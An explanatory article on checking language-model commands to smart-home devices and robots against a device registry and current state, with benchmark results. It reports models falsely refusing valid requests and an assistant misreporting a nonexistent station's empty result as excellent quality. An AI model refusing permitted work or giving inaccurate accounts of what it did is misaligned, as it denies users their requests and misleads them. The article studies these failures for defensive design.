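# Checking language-model commands to robots and smart devices against the real state of the environment

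## How a request becomes a device command, and how it goes wrong

Smart-home assistants and household robots increasingly use language models, programs trained to produce likely text, to turn a person's requests into commands. Other software then passes each command to a lamp, an oven, a lock or a robot's arm. Sometimes the command names a device that the home does not have, or a value that the device cannot take. Developers therefore compare commands with a record of the surroundings before a device carries them out. Programmers have always validated input, but language models make this harder because their wrong commands often look like right ones. Grounding means tying each part of a command to something that exists in the environment and can do what the person asked.

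### From words to action

The example throughout is a home with four devices: a living-room light and a balcony light, each with a brightness from 0 to 100; a living-room thermostat that accepts 16 to 30°C; and a front-door lock. *TRAIL* (Masood, Vasisht and Gupta, 2026) uses this home to motivate its own system, in which a model chooses from listed commands.

When someone says "dim the balcony light to 50%", software puts those words into a prompt, the text that the model reads, along with the home's device registry and current state. The registry lists the devices, the operations each one supports and the parameters each operation accepts. In this example, the balcony light is currently on at brightness 80, the living-room light is off, the thermostat is at 21°C and the front door is locked. A snapshot records which rooms, devices or objects exist at one moment and what state they are in.

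The model then writes `balcony.light.set_brightness(50)`, which gives, in order, the room, device, operation and parameter. *Proactive Rejection and Grounded Execution* (Jin, Ni and colleagues, 2026) writes the same four parts as a tuple ⟨r, d, f, p⟩, with f for the function. Ordinary program code splits the line into its parts, finds the balcony light's interface and sends it a message, and the bulb dims. Everything before that message is text, so a mistake caught before the message is sent has no effect on the device.

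Products differ in the steps between the request and the device command. Home Assistant, a widely used home-automation program, gives the model a set of tools, which are functions with a declared schema for their arguments. When the model calls a tool, the program validates the arguments against the schema. If the call fails, the program returns an error so that the model can try again. The sample code in the developer documentation allows ten such rounds.

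A robot usually needs more than one command to carry out a request. The model may pick a sequence of skills, such as finding, grasping and placing an object, or write a short program that calls them. *HEAL* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) studies a system in which a perception module first turns the camera image into a list of objects, each with its present state and the states it could take. From this list and the task, the language model writes goals in a logical notation, such as "washing machine: on" or "soap inside washing machine", and a planner then works out the movements. Instead of a list, some robots keep a scene graph, a map that stores rooms, furniture and objects as nodes and relations such as "on" or "inside" as links.

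A robot's actions depend on one another. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before it can run, and effects, which it makes true. For example, opening a cupboard has the effect "cupboard open", which is a precondition for putting a cup inside.

### What small models did in the example home

Masood and colleagues gave seven requests to three Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Models of this size can run inside the home, which keeps what people say there private. All three correctly handled the request for the balcony light at 50%, but results were worse for five of the other requests.

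| Request | Correct response | 1.5B model | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn on the bedroom AC | Refuse: no such device | Living-room thermostat to 24°C | Living-room thermostat to 26°C | `bedroom.AC.on()` |
| Set the balcony light to 150% | Refuse: out of range | `balcony.light.set_brightness(150)` | `balcony.light:set_brightness(120)` | `balcony.light.set_brightness(100)` |
| Turn off the light | Refuse: two lights | Living-room light off | Living-room light off | Living-room light off |
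| Living-room light at 40, and 2 degrees cooler (21°C now) | Brightness 40, thermostat to 19°C | Light on, thermostat to 20°C, no comma between the commands | Light on, thermostat to 18°C | Light on, thermostat to 19°C |
| Good night, secure the front door | Lock the door | `lock(front_door)` | `front_door.lock()` | Unlock the door, then lock it |

In the air-conditioner row, the 7B model invented a device. That was the safest of the three outputs, because nothing in the home would respond to it. The two smaller models produced valid commands, but with the thermostat at 21°C, these would have warmed the living room when the user presumably wanted a cooler bedroom.

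The device states that Masood and colleagues print with their prompt show the living-room light off and the balcony light on. If those states also held for the request "Turn off the light", all three models switched off the living-room light, which was already off, and left the balcony light on.

The test's prompt makes the models look worse than they might otherwise, because it told them to output only the device calls needed to satisfy the request and gave them no way to refuse. Other tests do allow refusal. *HomeBench* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a collection of valid and invalid instructions for 100 simulated homes, tells the model to write `error_input` when a device or function does not exist. The Qwen2.5 outputs are therefore good examples of failure, but they don't show how often a properly instructed model fails.

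### Why a model names a device that is not there

Part of the answer lies in how models learn. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, begin with pretraining, the stage in which a model fits the patterns of a large body of text. They tie the errors a model generates to a simpler yes-or-no question: is this candidate output valid? Their lower bound is

error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

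where the misclassification rate is how often the same model, used as a classifier, answers the yes-or-no question wrongly. |V| and |E| count the valid and the erroneous outputs that are plausible, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are. The last two terms are small when plausible errors far outnumber valid outputs and the model is well calibrated. Facts without a pattern are the hard case. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained model to invent at least 20% of the birthdays it gives.

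Whether a particular bedroom has an air conditioner is a fact of that sort. A model's training data is unlikely to describe that bedroom, but it describes many others that have air conditioners. However, the prompt for the example home listed every device, so missing information cannot fully explain the error.

Models tuned to do well on tests also gain by guessing, because most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know". *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) adds that later stages of training reward agreement, because human raters prefer responses that agree with them. A user who asks to turn on the bedroom AC assumes there is one, and the agreeable response is to turn it on.

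Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Trap*, measured this habit with 296 requests that each required one specific tool. They withheld that tool and gave the model either no tools or one irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. A language model judged whether each response invented a tool or misused the irrelevant one. Qwen2.5-7B did so in 35% of cases with no tools and 55% with the irrelevant tool. For the newer Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning mode off, the figures were 4% and 36%.

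The gap in that last pair matters for homes. A newer model had nearly stopped inventing tools when it had none, but the problem returned in more than a third of cases when it had one useless tool. In a home, every request comes with a long list of devices that are useless in the same way, because they have nothing to do with the request.

More reasoning did not help. Switching on Qwen3-8B's reasoning mode raised the second figure to 57%. Yin and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning to reason before calling tools. Its score on a separate tool-use test rose from 13.6 to 23.5, but its failure rates with the right tool missing went to 90% and 100%, so training that improves a model's tool calling does not necessarily teach it when not to call a tool.

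Kalai and colleagues' yes-or-no question, "is this valid?", also suggests a remedy. For device commands, ordinary code can answer part of that question without guessing, by looking the device up in the snapshot or registry. A rule-based verifier is code that uses this lookup, and no language model, to accept or reject a proposed command. How much of the question it can answer depends on what went wrong.

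### Kinds of failure, and what a lookup can catch

A command is invalid if it names a device or object that is not present, an operation that is not supported, or a value outside the allowed range. Several of the most troublesome failures involve commands with none of these faults.

| Failure | Example | Can a lookup catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Absent room or device | `bedroom.AC.on()` | Yes |
| Unsupported operation | Setting a brightness on the door lock | Yes, if the registry lists operations |
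| Parameter out of range or invented | Brightness 150; brightness 120 when the request was for 150 | Out of range: yes. Invented but within range: no |
| Malformed syntax | A colon where a full stop belongs | Yes, when the code fails to parse it |
| Forced grounding | Thermostat to 24°C in place of the missing AC | No |
| Missing prerequisite step | Placing a cup in a closed cupboard | Only with recorded states and preconditions |
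| Possible, but not what the user meant | Living-room light off | No |

A hallucinated parameter is a value, mode or identifier that neither the request nor the environment supports. The 3B model's brightness of 120 is an example. A range check stops it only because it exceeds 100, and the command would have gone through if the model had written 70. The 7B model's brightness of 100 is harder to judge because a person who asks for 150% may well want the lamp at full brightness, though Masood and colleagues count the output as wrong.

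Malformed syntax is a common error, partly because checkers can be too strict about format. Li and colleagues found that 34% of GPT-4o's errors involved output in the wrong format. In their example, the model put quotation marks around a heating mode, `"fan_only"`, where the expected command had none. A more tolerant parser would have accepted it.

Exact name matching can also go wrong. Chakraborty and colleagues replaced object names in the scene with synonyms, so the request was to put the soap in the bucket but the scene listed detergent and a pail. The model correctly put the detergent in the pail, but in the same output it wrote "bucket" for the object to place beside the basin. A strict lookup rejects that second goal even though the object is there. This is a false refusal, in which the system refuses a request that the machine could have carried out.

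In forced grounding, a model matches a request for something absent to the nearest thing that does exist, and acts on that. A lookup cannot catch this error, because every part of the resulting command is real. Larger models do it too. In the robot tests by Chakraborty and colleagues, a request to turn on a washing machine in a scene without one led to a goal of turning on the shower. When asked to pick up and stroke a cat that was not there, a model labelled the goal impossible and then produced the goal of grabbing a pair of trousers.

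The problem with the front-door request is similarly easy to miss. Each of the 7B model's two commands is valid on its own, but the first unlocks a locked door at bedtime, and the door would stay unlocked if the second message got lost.

Sometimes a model fails by omitting a command, which leaves nothing to check. Li and colleagues report a case in which GPT-4o refused to set a bedroom light to 50% because the light was off. In the two-part request above, all three Qwen2.5 models switched the living-room light on but left out the brightness command. Omissions are a particular risk in mixed instructions, which are single requests that the home can carry out only in part. Researchers therefore often score by exact match, which counts a request as correct only if every command and every refusal in the output is right. They also report the rejection rate, the share of impossible requests that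 a system correctly refuses. A system that refused everything would score 100% on that measure, so it means little without a count of false refusals.

### Four places for a check

Forced grounding is still easy to see before generation, when only the person's words exist and the model has not yet turned "bedroom AC" into a thermostat setting. Jin and colleagues use a language model at this stage to compare the request with the snapshot and classify it as valid, invalid or mixed. However, that model can misread the home in the same ways as the one that generates the command.

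During generation, software can restrict the model to rooms, devices and operations in the registry, so that it cannot write `bedroom.AC.on()` if no bedroom AC is registered. But unless the options include "none of these", the model may choose a registered device that doesn't match the request. This error, forced grounding, is harder to stop than an invented device.

The rule-based verifier checks each command after the model generates it, at the last point before a device carries it out. In the example home, it would reject the command to the invented air conditioner and the one setting brightness to 150. It would pass both thermostat commands unless its designer also gave it a way to compare the command with the request.

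After execution, the device can report problems that no earlier lookup could have shown. Google's *Errors and exceptions*, documentation for makers of smart-home devices, gives the example of a jammed door lock. It also lists `deviceDoorOpen`, a missing prerequisite, which prompts the user to close the door and try again. Amazon's *Guide to eliminating 5 common Alexa Smart Home skill errors* (2024) describes `ENDPOINT_UNREACHABLE`, for a device that has gone offline. Device interfaces also repeat some of the earlier checks. Amazon specifies `NO_SUCH_ENDPOINT` for a device that the customer has deleted, and Bosch's *API Errors* includes an error for a value outside the allowed range. None of these codes covers a valid command sent to the wrong device, because a thermostat that receives "24°C", for example, has no record of what the person said.

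A reply helps only if the software reads it correctly. *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) describes a factory assistant whose tools accepted any text as an identifier. Asked about defects at the bonding station, the model queried a station called BOND-1, which did not exist. The database returned no rows, and the model interpreted this as no defects and reported excellent quality. The real bonding station had the worst defect rate on the line that week. The tool returned the same empty result whether a station had no defects or did not exist, and an error code for a nonexistent station would have exposed the mistake. In a later experiment with 72 calls of this kind, the model invented 43% of the identifiers.

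The assistant's message to the user also needs checking. *ToolHACE* (2026), a dataset of faulty assistant responses, uses the label "Missing Tool" for answers that refer to an action no available tool can perform, such as a booking made without any booking tool. An assistant in the example home could send no command and still tell the user that the bedroom air conditioner is on. Comparing that message with the log of executed commands would catch the error.

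## Measuring how often agents accept impossible requests

Before adding a check, a developer should measure how often the agent goes wrong without one. This takes two sets of requests for the same home, one that its devices can carry out and one that they can't.

In *Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model*, Kasnesis, Chatzigeorgiou and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on possible and impossible requests in two working Home Assistant installations, a household and an office. The smallest model, Qwen3.5 0.8B, refused all 39 impossible requests and all 77 possible ones because it returned an empty list of actions every time. Two somewhat larger models had similar overall accuracy, 51% and 56%, but failed in opposite ways. Qwen3.5 4B refused 56 of the 77 possible requests, while Gemma4 E2B acted on 34 of the 39 impossible ones.

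The impossible requests need to be believable, since people rarely ask their homes for something absurd. Kasnesis and colleagues asked for devices that only the other building had, and for absent devices with plausible names. The agent also needs an agreed way to refuse, such as a fixed word or an empty list. Keeping the raw outputs as well as the scores is useful because a correct refusal in the wrong format can look like a wrong decision, a problem that affects the best-known result in this field.

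### HomeBench's 100 simulated homes

HomeBench, which Li and colleagues released in May 2025, contains more than 170,000 requests. Its homes exist only as Python code, and each has twelve rooms and at least 47 devices of at least ten types.

The code that builds a room keeps one list of the devices present and another of those absent. A living room, for example, gets either an air conditioner or both a heater and a fan, and the devices it doesn't get go on the absent list. Devices of the same type also differ in their functions. Li and colleagues wrote commands for absent devices and missing functions, and had GPT-3.5 rephrase each as something a person might say. For requests with several parts, they drew commands at random from the valid and invalid pools. They checked a 10% sample of the requests for each home.

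A developer can do the same with a real home's device registry by listing devices and functions that a similar home might have but this one lacks. This method doesn't cover out-of-range values, such as a brightness of 150, so those need separate test requests.

HomeBench has five types of request:

| Type | Example | Correct output | Number in test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, one device | Balcony light to brightness 50 | `balcony.light.set_brightness(50)` | 6,187 |
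| Invalid, one device | Pause the living-room media player (there is none) | `error_input` | 6,765 |
| Valid, several devices | Cool the guest bedroom, dim the foyer light, turn up the study dehumidifier | Three commands | 245 |
| Invalid, several devices | Three requests that the home can't carry out | `error_input` three times | 97 |
| Mixed | Five requests, two of them impossible | Three commands and `error_input` twice | 4,072 |

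The prompt lists every device with its state, its functions and the range of each adjustable value, which takes more than 3,000 tokens. It also includes the `error_input` instruction. Li and colleagues ran each model with this prompt alone and again with four worked examples added. *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?* (2026), a study of models shrunk by removing parts, still uses essentially the same prompt.

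There are two scores. One is exact match, which HomeBench calls the success rate. The other is F1, which gives credit for partly correct answers and counts each `error_input` as an operation. Precision P is the share of operations in the output that are correct, recall R is the share of the required operations that the output contains, and

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose a model correctly handles four parts of a five-part mixed request but sends a command to an absent device for the fifth. Precision and recall are both 4/5, so F1 is 80%, but exact match is zero.

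### How the models of early 2025 did

These are exact-match scores, in percent. All but the last row are for prompts with four examples.

| Model | Valid, one | Invalid, one | Valid, several | Invalid, several | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.0 | 14.1 | 37.6 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 77.2 | 69.3 | 45.3 | 3.1 | 5.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 82.3 | 35.8 | 51.0 | 6.2 | 3.0 |
| GPT-4o | 74.3 | 87.1 | 45.7 | 61.9 | 23.4 |
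| o3-mini | 83.8 | 88.4 | 57.5 | 64.0 | 38.5 |
| GPT-4o, no examples | 46.7 | 79.1 | 13.9 | 0.0 | 2.1 |

A model that follows valid commands well may still be poor at refusing invalid ones. Qwen2.5-72B did better than Qwen2.5-32B on valid requests but refused only about half as many invalid ones. Qwen2.5-7B handled two thirds of valid requests but accepted or otherwise mishandled 86% of invalid ones.

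The model o3-mini, a small OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, did best of the 13 but still got only 38.5% of mixed instructions entirely right. Its F1 on the same instructions was 85.6. The two figures are consistent because a mixed instruction in the test set has 6.2 parts on average. If a model gets each part right 85.6% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it will get all the parts right about 38% of the time (0.856^6.2 ≈ 0.38). The same calculation for GPT-4o, with an F1 of 79.0, gives 23%, which matches what Li and colleagues measured.

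So there is little sign that mixing possible and impossible parts in itself confuses these models. Longer instructions just have more parts to get wrong. This is encouraging for anyone building a check, because a small gain in accuracy on each part produces a larger gain on the whole instruction. Raising the accuracy on each part from 86% to 95% would raise exact match on a typical mixed instruction from 38% to about 73%.

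### Why GPT-4o scored zero

Li and colleagues report in their abstract that GPT-4o succeeded on 0.0% of multi-device requests in which every part was invalid. They present this as evidence that the best models still perform badly on such requests. Taken at face value, the result suggests that GPT-4o never recognised a wholly impossible request.

That is hard to reconcile with the rest of the results. With the same prompt, GPT-4o correctly refused 79% of invalid requests for one device. On the requests where it scored zero, its F1 was 55, so much of its output was correct.

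The output format probably explains much of the 0% exact match. A correct answer must contain one `error_input` for each impossible part, but the instruction in the prompt doesn't mention this. A model that answers a two-part impossible request with a single `error_input` has refused it, and no device would move, but it scores 1/2 on recall, 67% on F1 and zero on exact match. The all-invalid requests in the test set have 2.3 parts on average. A model that always wrote `error_input` once would score 0% on exact match and about 61% on F1, not far from GPT-4o's 55%.

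The results with the four examples support this explanation. None of the examples is an all-invalid request, but one is a mixed request whose answer contains `error_input` twice. Adding them to the prompt raised the success rate from 0% to 61.9% for GPT-4o, 79.2% for OpenAI's o1-mini and 64.0% for o3-mini. Four examples seem unlikely to have taught these models to recognise absent devices, given how often GPT-4o already did so for single requests.

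For small models, a score of 0% does mean that they hardly ever refused requests in this category. Llama 3 8B also scored 0%, and its F1 was 0.5 without examples and only 2.7 with them. Even GPT-4o, at 61.9%, got 37 of the 97 requests wrong.

A developer can avoid this problem by showing the exact refusal format in the prompt and also scoring whether any device would have changed state. When a request is wholly impossible, this second measure matters more than the number of error markers.

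### What GPT-4o got wrong

Li and colleagues sorted GPT-4o's failures into three kinds: refusing a valid request, overlooking something in the prompt, and using the wrong format. Their counts match the run with four examples, so they cover the failures that remained after the model had seen how to answer.

On valid requests for one device, GPT-4o failed 1,593 times out of 6,187. It wrongly refused 805 requests (13%), used the wrong format in 668 cases and overlooked something in 120. It also failed to refuse 13% of the invalid requests for one device (873 of 6,765), so it made the two opposite errors at about the same rate, which is not obvious from the headline scores.

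The format errors are the easiest to fix. A more tolerant parser that recovered all 668 would have raised success on valid single requests from 74% to 85% without changing the model.

The 873 failures on invalid requests all belong to the "overlooked" group. In one example, a person asks to set the storage room's air purifier to strong mode. The room has no air purifier, but GPT-4o writes a command for one anyway. A rule-based verifier would reject that command. But the count doesn't separate invented devices like this one from forced grounding, so it doesn't show how many of the 873 a lookup would have caught.

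GPT-4o failed on 3,121 mixed instructions, some for more than one reason. It overlooked something in 44% of these, used the wrong format in about 40%, and refused a part that was possible in 23%.

A model can also reject more invalid requests without getting better at recognizing them. When Li and colleagues shortened the prompt by retrieving only the rooms that seemed relevant, the retrieval often picked the wrong rooms. Qwen2.5 then did worse on valid requests but better on invalid ones, probably because it refused requests for devices missing from the prompt.

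Answer keys also need checking. In one printed example, the user asks to turn down the media player on the balcony, but the expected command changes the one in the living room. If the dataset contains the same error, a model gets credit for forced grounding, in this case for changing a device the user didn't ask about.

### What newer models do

Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026), in *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents*, ran newer models on 250 of HomeBench's mixed instructions. Without prompt tuning, GPT-5 mini, Grok 4.1 and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b all had F1 scores between 86 and 87. Grok 4.1 had the best score, 89.9, after software tuned the prompt. The margin of error is about 6 points, so these models are hard to tell apart. The paper reports no exact-match scores, but the earlier calculation suggests that an F1 of 90 means getting roughly half of mixed instructions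 entirely right.

That looks like modest progress over o3-mini's 85.6, though the comparison is loose because Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez average F1 over requests. DeepSeek-R1 allows a better comparison because it appears in both studies. Li and colleagues measured its F1 at 23 without examples and 78 with them. In the newer study, it scored 79 without any tuning of the prompt. The gap between 23 and 79 for the same model again suggests that many of HomeBench's scores without examples reflect the set-up as much as the model.

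In more recent tests on the two Home Assistant installations, Kasnesis and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 acted on none of the 39 impossible requests. Sonnet 5 also carried out all but one of the 77 possible requests correctly, far better than anything in HomeBench's original results. These results are partly due to the prompt, which forbids substituting a different device, includes an example in which the right answer is to do nothing, and states that acting on the wrong device is much worse than not acting. The same prompt did not stop Gemma4 E2B from acting on impossible requests, so firm wording alone does not ensure refusal.

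Zero failures in 39 impossible requests is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 7%. A tester would need around 300 such requests without a failure to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 1%.

The live system soon produced a counterexample. A user asked, "when the livingroom door opens turn on the lights there", but the home had no door sensor. With Sonnet 5 handling every step, the system switched on every light in the house. Two cheaper configurations, which used smaller local models for some or all steps, correctly replied that there was no door sensor. One person judged these trials and knew which configuration was running, but recognizing that every light had come on required little interpretation.

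Sonnet 5 also did poorly in a small separate test of planning automations, which are rules that run later or in response to an event. It refused only one of five automations that the home couldn't support, while Haiku 4.5 refused four. The test prompt contains no instructions for handling impossible requests. Five cases are too few to rank the models, but they show that a good rejection rate for direct commands may not carry over to other parts of the same product.

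Across all nine models, Kasnesis and colleagues counted 70 commands issued in response to impossible requests. Of these, 53 named a device that existed in the home, so a verifier that only checked names against the registry would have stopped at most the other 17. Many of the test requests closely resemble something the home does have, which makes substitution likely, but users' real mistakes probably resemble something in the home too.

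### When the agent has to look first

HomeBench describes the whole home in the prompt. In SimuHome, a simulator and test by Seo, Yang and colleagues (2025, revised March 2026), the agent starts without that information. It has to call tools to list the devices in a room, read their states and operate them.

The simulator follows Matter, an industry standard for how smart-home devices communicate and which commands they accept. It models 17 types of device and enforces dependencies, such as having to switch on an air conditioner before setting its fan speed. Devices gradually change the temperature, humidity and air quality around them, and lights change the brightness of a room.

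The test has 600 episodes, each with one request in one home. There are six kinds of request, with 50 possible and 50 impossible episodes for each. Seo and colleagues include three causes of impossibility:

- The device does not exist in the room.
- The relevant devices exist but are already running at their limit. For example, a person complains about the heat when every cooling device is at its highest setting.
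- The times in the request contradict each other or the state of a device.

A registry alone can reveal only the missing device. The other two causes require the current state of the home, and sometimes the time.

An agent gets credit only if it also made the necessary lookups, so a lucky guess doesn't count. For example, it must have listed the devices in the utility room before controlling one of them. For impossible requests, another language model reads the agent's steps and decides whether the agent recognised and explained the problem. On a sample of 70 episodes, this model's judgements agreed well with people's (Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.83).

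The agent's prompt already contains a warning that users may ask for devices that don't exist, and an instruction to tell them so. Success rates, in percent, were as follows:

| Request | GPT-4.1, possible | GPT-5.1, possible | GPT-4.1, impossible | GPT-5.1, impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question about a device or room | 98 | 100 | 82 | 94 |
| Indirect request, such as "It feels sticky" | 44 | 80 | 44 | 50 |
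| Explicit device command | 84 | 86 | 88 | 92 |

Each figure comes from 50 episodes, so one episode changes it by two percentage points. GPT-5.1 leads on impossible commands by two episodes, which could easily be chance.

When a person makes an indirect request, such as saying that the office is chilly, the models usually do something even if the request is impossible. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best of the 18 models on impossible indirect requests, but scored only 56%. GPT-5.1, which reasons at length before acting, did hardly better than GPT-4.1 on these requests, although it was much better at satisfying the possible ones. Some of its lead on possible requests comes from the scoring, because GPT-4.1 often dimmed lights over two or three seconds and the simulator checked the brightness too early. GPT-4.1 would have scored 62% if the simulator had waited three seconds before checking, which would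 still have left GPT-5.1 clearly ahead.

GPT-4.1's mistakes support the same conclusion. It failed 43 of the 150 impossible episodes in the table. Seo and colleagues judge that in 37 of these the model noticed the problem but responded wrongly. For example, when asked to warm the kitchen with a heat pump that wasn't there, it used the heat pump in the living room. In such cases the agent has already looked and found nothing, so requiring more lookups would not help. A registry check would not help either, because this is forced grounding.

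The words of a request don't always identify the device. *OmniSmartHome* (Jung, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) adds images and room sound to this simulator, so a person can point at a lamp and say "turn that off". It keeps the same three causes of impossibility. Gemini 3.1 Pro carries out about 95% of simple commands in another simulated home, *SMH-Bench* (2026). In *OmniSmartHome*, it identified the right device 95% of the time when the speaker named it and 76% of the time when the speaker pointed. These identification figures pool possible and impossible requests, so they provide neither a rejection rate nor a false refusal rate.

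Jung and colleagues examined individual failures by four other models on requests such as "turn off the AC in my room", where the agent must work out who is speaking. The agents often failed without looking up any information about the user. In most of these cases, they either reported that no such device existed or chose a device in the room where the user was standing. The same missing lookup can therefore cause both false refusals and forced grounding.

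### Robots with the wrong scene

For robots, the most direct measurement comes from the June 2025 study by Chakraborty and colleagues. They took tasks from an existing test in two household simulators, VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR, and created 2,574 prompts in which the task and the scene didn't match. They made four kinds of change:

- **Distractor:** they added an absent object to the task description, such as a refrigerator in a laundry task.
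- **Missing object:** they removed something the task needs from the scene.
- **Synonyms:** they renamed the objects in the scene, so that a bucket became a pail.
- **Contradiction:** they replaced the whole scene with an unrelated one. The robot might have to put soap in a washing machine when the scene contains only a table and a plate.

The right response to the contradiction is an empty plan. The main score is the share of objects in the model's output that aren't in the scene. These are the percentages for VirtualHome:

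| Model | Original prompt | Distractor | Missing object | Synonyms | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.5 | 12.8 | 22.8 | 8.0 | 37.6 |
| GPT-4o | 1.0 | 2.9 | 7.6 | 22.6 | 36.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 0.6 | 22.4 | 5.7 | 36.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no reasoning | 1.3 | 2.1 | 14.4 | 12.7 | 18.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.1 | 2.2 | 16.6 | 31.0 | 14.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 6.0 |

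GPT-4o almost never mentioned an absent object when the task suited the scene, but when nothing in the scene suited the task, more than a third of the objects it named were absent. Testing a robot's planner only on tasks that suit the scene would have missed this. A second measure is the percentage of absent objects that a model names in its output. When the task contradicted the scene, this was 61% for GPT-4o, 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 20% for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

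The rates were generally lower in BEHAVIOR, where the task descriptions specify what to move and where. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash named no absent objects there under contradiction, but GPT-4o still had a rate of 32% on the main score.

Reasoning doubled Gemini 2.5 Flash's failure rate under contradiction, from 18% to 36%. Yin and colleagues similarly found that Qwen3-8B misused tools more often with its reasoning mode on. GPT-5.1's results in SimuHome seem to suggest the opposite, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-4.1 differ in much more than reasoning. The Gemini comparison changes only the reasoning setting on one model, so it is better evidence about the effect of reasoning, at least for models of that generation.

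The table's synonym column counts any return to an object's original name as an error, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 31% matters mostly for systems that match names strictly. The contradiction column misses substitutions. The model that turned on a shower in place of the missing washing machine named no absent object, so its plan counts as free of hallucination. Chakraborty and colleagues took this and similar examples from Claude and Gemini models, which have the lowest rates in the table. A test for robots should therefore also record how often the model returns an empty plan when the task is impossible.

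Chakraborty and colleagues also gave three smaller models feedback and asked them to revise their plans. General advice about staying within the scene helped only a little. Naming the absent objects worked better. Under contradiction, this feedback reduced the share of absent objects mentioned in the plans from 66% to 25% for Llama 3 8B, from 67% to 35% for Gemma 2 9B, and from 71% to 42% for Qwen 14B.

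## Recording what exists and what state it is in

Chakraborty and colleagues tested robot planners in simulated scenes, so they knew which objects each scene contained. In a real home, someone has to build a registry of those objects, and errors in the registry cause errors in the check. A rule-based verifier rejects every command to the balcony light if the registry omits it, and approves commands that do nothing if the registry still lists a lamp that the owner has thrown away.

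### Separating the registry from the current state

Rooms, devices, operations and allowed ranges change only when someone installs, moves or updates something, but brightness, temperature and whether a device responds can change at any moment. Storing the current values separately lets software refresh them often without rebuilding the rest.

*Thoughtful Things* (King, Yu and colleagues, 2024) makes the same distinction for a lamp and a thermostat run by small language models. For each high-level state of a device, such as "cool" for a thermostat, a template lists the settings that apply and their valid ranges. A snapshot holds the current values. Because the templates differ by state, a verifier may need the thermostat's current state to check whether a setting is valid.

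For the balcony light in the example home, the registry entry could look like this:

```
"balcony.light": {
  "room": "balcony",
  "names": ["balcony light", "patio lamp"],
  "exposed_to_model": true,
  "operations": {
    "turn_on": {},
    "turn_off": {},
    "set_brightness": {
      "brightness": {"type": "int", "range": [0, 100]}
    }
  }
}
```

Its entry in the snapshot is shorter:

```
"balcony.light": {
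  "available": true,
  "state": "on",
  "brightness": 80,
  "read_at": "21:14:03"
}
```

The `available` field distinguishes a light that is off from one that has lost its connection. The time of the reading matters because the values can change before the command runs.

Small differences in format affect which errors a verifier can catch. HomeBench's prompt lists the function as `set_brightness(brightness:int)` and gives the allowed range elsewhere, next to the light's current brightness. A verifier built from the function list alone would accept a brightness of 150. In *SMH-Bench*, each operation includes the range of its arguments, and the simulator rejects an invalid call before changing anything. The ranges should also come from the device itself, because ranges vary. A brightness of 0 is valid in the example home but not in SMH-Bench's simulator, where lights accept 1 to 100.

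Some devices have several parts. A ceiling fan with a lamp needs separate operations, `light.turn_on` and `fan.turn_on`, or a request for light may start the fan. Rooms can also contain other rooms. *SMH-Bench* records that a bathroom belongs to the master bedroom, and software needs this information to interpret "all the bedroom lights".

### Which devices Home Assistant lets a model see

Home Assistant stores a home as entities, each a single sensor, control or function. Its voice assistant, Assist, works only with entities that the user has exposed, and language models connected through the same interface get the same list. According to Home Assistant's *Best practices with Assist*, no entity is exposed until the user chooses it. Home Assistant's *Exposing entities to Assist* explains that this is meant to prevent people from accidentally operating locks and garage doors by voice.

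The actual list of exposed entities is still worth reading. In the forum post *YAML configuration for exposed entities to local voice assistant*, Linwood reports that Assist had included one of two door locks by default, though Linwood had expected it to include neither.

Limiting which entities are exposed also keeps the prompt short. Home Assistant advises exposing the bare minimum, because each extra entity adds to the cost of a request. For people running models on their own hardware, Home Assistant's *Ollama* recommends exposing fewer than 25 entities, about half the number of devices in HomeBench's smallest home. The exposed entities have to fit into the model's context window, which is 8,192 tokens by default.

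A model can be given control of devices that are not on the list. Home Assistant offers administrators a second set of tools that reaches everything in the home, though it does not work from voice satellites, the microphones placed around a house. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez found the exposed-entity interface too limited for their own deployment and connected their agents to the program's general web interface instead. A developer who does this has to rebuild the restriction. Home Assistant's *Exposing scripts to LLM conversation agents* explains that scripts are given to the model as tools and do not appear in its list of entities. A script that unlocks the front door may therefore give a model control of a lock that the owner never exposed.

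A device can exist but be off limits to the assistant because the owner has not exposed it. Suppose this is true of the front-door lock. A verifier that reads only the full registry would approve a command to the lock, which the owner meant to prevent, while one that reads only the list of exposed devices would wrongly report that there is no lock. With both lists, the assistant can correctly answer that it isn't allowed to control the lock.

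Registering devices under the wrong type causes false refusals. Assist matches verbs to device types, so if the main water valve is set up as a switch, a person can turn it on but cannot ask Assist to open it. Missing names have a similar effect, so Home Assistant lets users add aliases such as "television" for "TV".

### Three ways to supply the state

| Method | What the model starts with | Typical failure |
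|---|---|---|
| Whole snapshot in the prompt | Every exposed device and its current values | The prompt is long and the model overlooks an entry |
| Retrieved parts | The rooms or devices that seem relevant | The device that the request needs is missing |
| Live queries | Names and rooms, plus tools for looking up the rest | The agent doesn't look, or makes too many calls |

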